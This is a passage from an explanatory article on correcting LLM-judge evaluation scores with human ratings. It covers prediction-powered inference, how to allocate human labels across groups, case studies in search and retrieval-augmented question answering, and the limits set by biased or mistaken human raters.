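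If the judge predicts human ratings well for some kinds of item and poorly for others, people should rate a larger share of the items it predicts poorly. Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, with r² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The most efficient design has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Rating the same share of both groups would take about 102. The gain is modest, never exceeding 13% in Kim's calculations.

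Kim overstates the framework's novelty by calling it the first principled basis for such decisions. Chaganty and colleagues had already suggested using their variance formula to choose the sample size, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes software for similar calculations. Kim's contribution is a simple rule for evaluations with LLM judges.

### Tests in search and question answering

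For search, the evaluator has to decide whether an item is a single result or a query, because people label single results but precision at k, such as the precision@10 used for the Brazilian legal documents, is calculated for each query. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) has the judge estimate the probability that each of the top k results is relevant. The average of these probabilities is the query's expected precision, which serves as the automated score. The r that matters is then the correlation between automated and human precision across queries.

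On a public collection of shopping queries, Divekar combined human labels for 30 queries with Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments for 60,000. This reduced the standard error of precision at 4 from 4.45 to 3.50 points. The 38% drop in variance made the 30 human-labeled queries as informative as about 48 would be without the automated judgments, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.62. Sonnet's judgments cost $946. Claude 3 Haiku's cost $79 and made the 30 queries as informative as about 40.

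Most of that money was unnecessary, since Divekar found nearly the same standard error with 3,000 automatically judged queries as with 60,000. The formula predicts this, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 30 human-rated queries. At the same price per query, Sonnet's judgments of 3,000 queries would have cost about 47 dollars.

Divekar also used the method at work to compare three versions of a search system. The method combined 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, with 8,400 automated judgments. It ranked the two new versions above the existing one, while uncorrected automated scores could not distinguish the three. A live experiment with customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version increased daily sales by about 4%.

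This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a random guess would put three systems in the right order one time in six. Divekar attributes the uncorrected scores' failure to an upward bias that was similar for all three systems, but an equal bias would leave the differences between them unchanged. The judge must also have missed or compressed some of the differences.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, report a much smaller gain. They evaluated programs that search for documents and then write an answer from them. For one program, they started with 200 answers that had trusted labels and added 5,000 that only GPT-4o-mini had judged. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed from 12.5 percentage points to 11.5, and the average error of the estimate hardly changed.

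The judge accepted 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones. Since only about 30% of the program's answers were correct, more than half of those the judge accepted were wrong. These rates imply an r of about 0.42, so adding the 5,000 automated labels to the 200 trusted ones should give about the same precision as 240 trusted labels. The formula predicts an interval of 11.4 points, very close to the actual 11.5, even though von Däniken and colleagues used a different statistical method.

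### Whether the human ratings deserve the trust

Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections of this kind, with results that seem to contradict the theory. When analyses used the models' labels without correction, alone or mixed with some human ones, they found a significant difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. Confidence-driven inference, a correction method, needed only 100 human labels to bring this down to the intended 5%. But the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

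Most of the extra misses occur because the corrected intervals account for errors in the automated labels. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of those labels as certain, so it finds many differences, both real and false. It is more surprising that human labels alone did better than the corrected combination, since with the best weight the combination should never be less precise. In practice, researchers have to estimate that weight, and some of the methods also estimate a model of the judge's errors. Estimating these adds uncertainty, which can outweigh the gain when r is low. The result is a good reason to also compute the interval from human ratings alone and, when planning a study, to expect little benefit from a scorer with a low r.

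Some researchers try to correct a judge without human ratings by removing a preference they assume it has, such as for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that removing the preference for length made a judge worse at finding the best summaries on SummEval, because longer summaries also received higher human scores there. The adjustment helped on a benchmark where people did not share the preference. Researchers need human ratings to tell which case applies.

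All corrections move the automated average towards the average that the human raters would have given to everything, so they carry over any bias in the raters. If the raters are 0.2 too generous, the corrected estimate will be 0.2 too high. The opening calculation applies to these raters as well, so no number of their ratings, with or without a scorer, can give a more accurate estimate than 25 unbiased ones. Kim acknowledges that the method assumes trustworthy raters and does nothing about inconsistent ones.

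A misunderstanding that the raters share is worse than inconsistency, because the confidence interval doesn't account for it. For example, correcting a judge with the SummEval crowdworkers' ratings would have produced a precise estimate of something that barely correlates with the experts' view of relevance. At Bing, where GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences better than crowdworkers did, correcting its labels with crowdworkers' ratings could have made the estimates worse. The searchers' own labels would have been the right ones to use, even if the company could collect only a few hundred.
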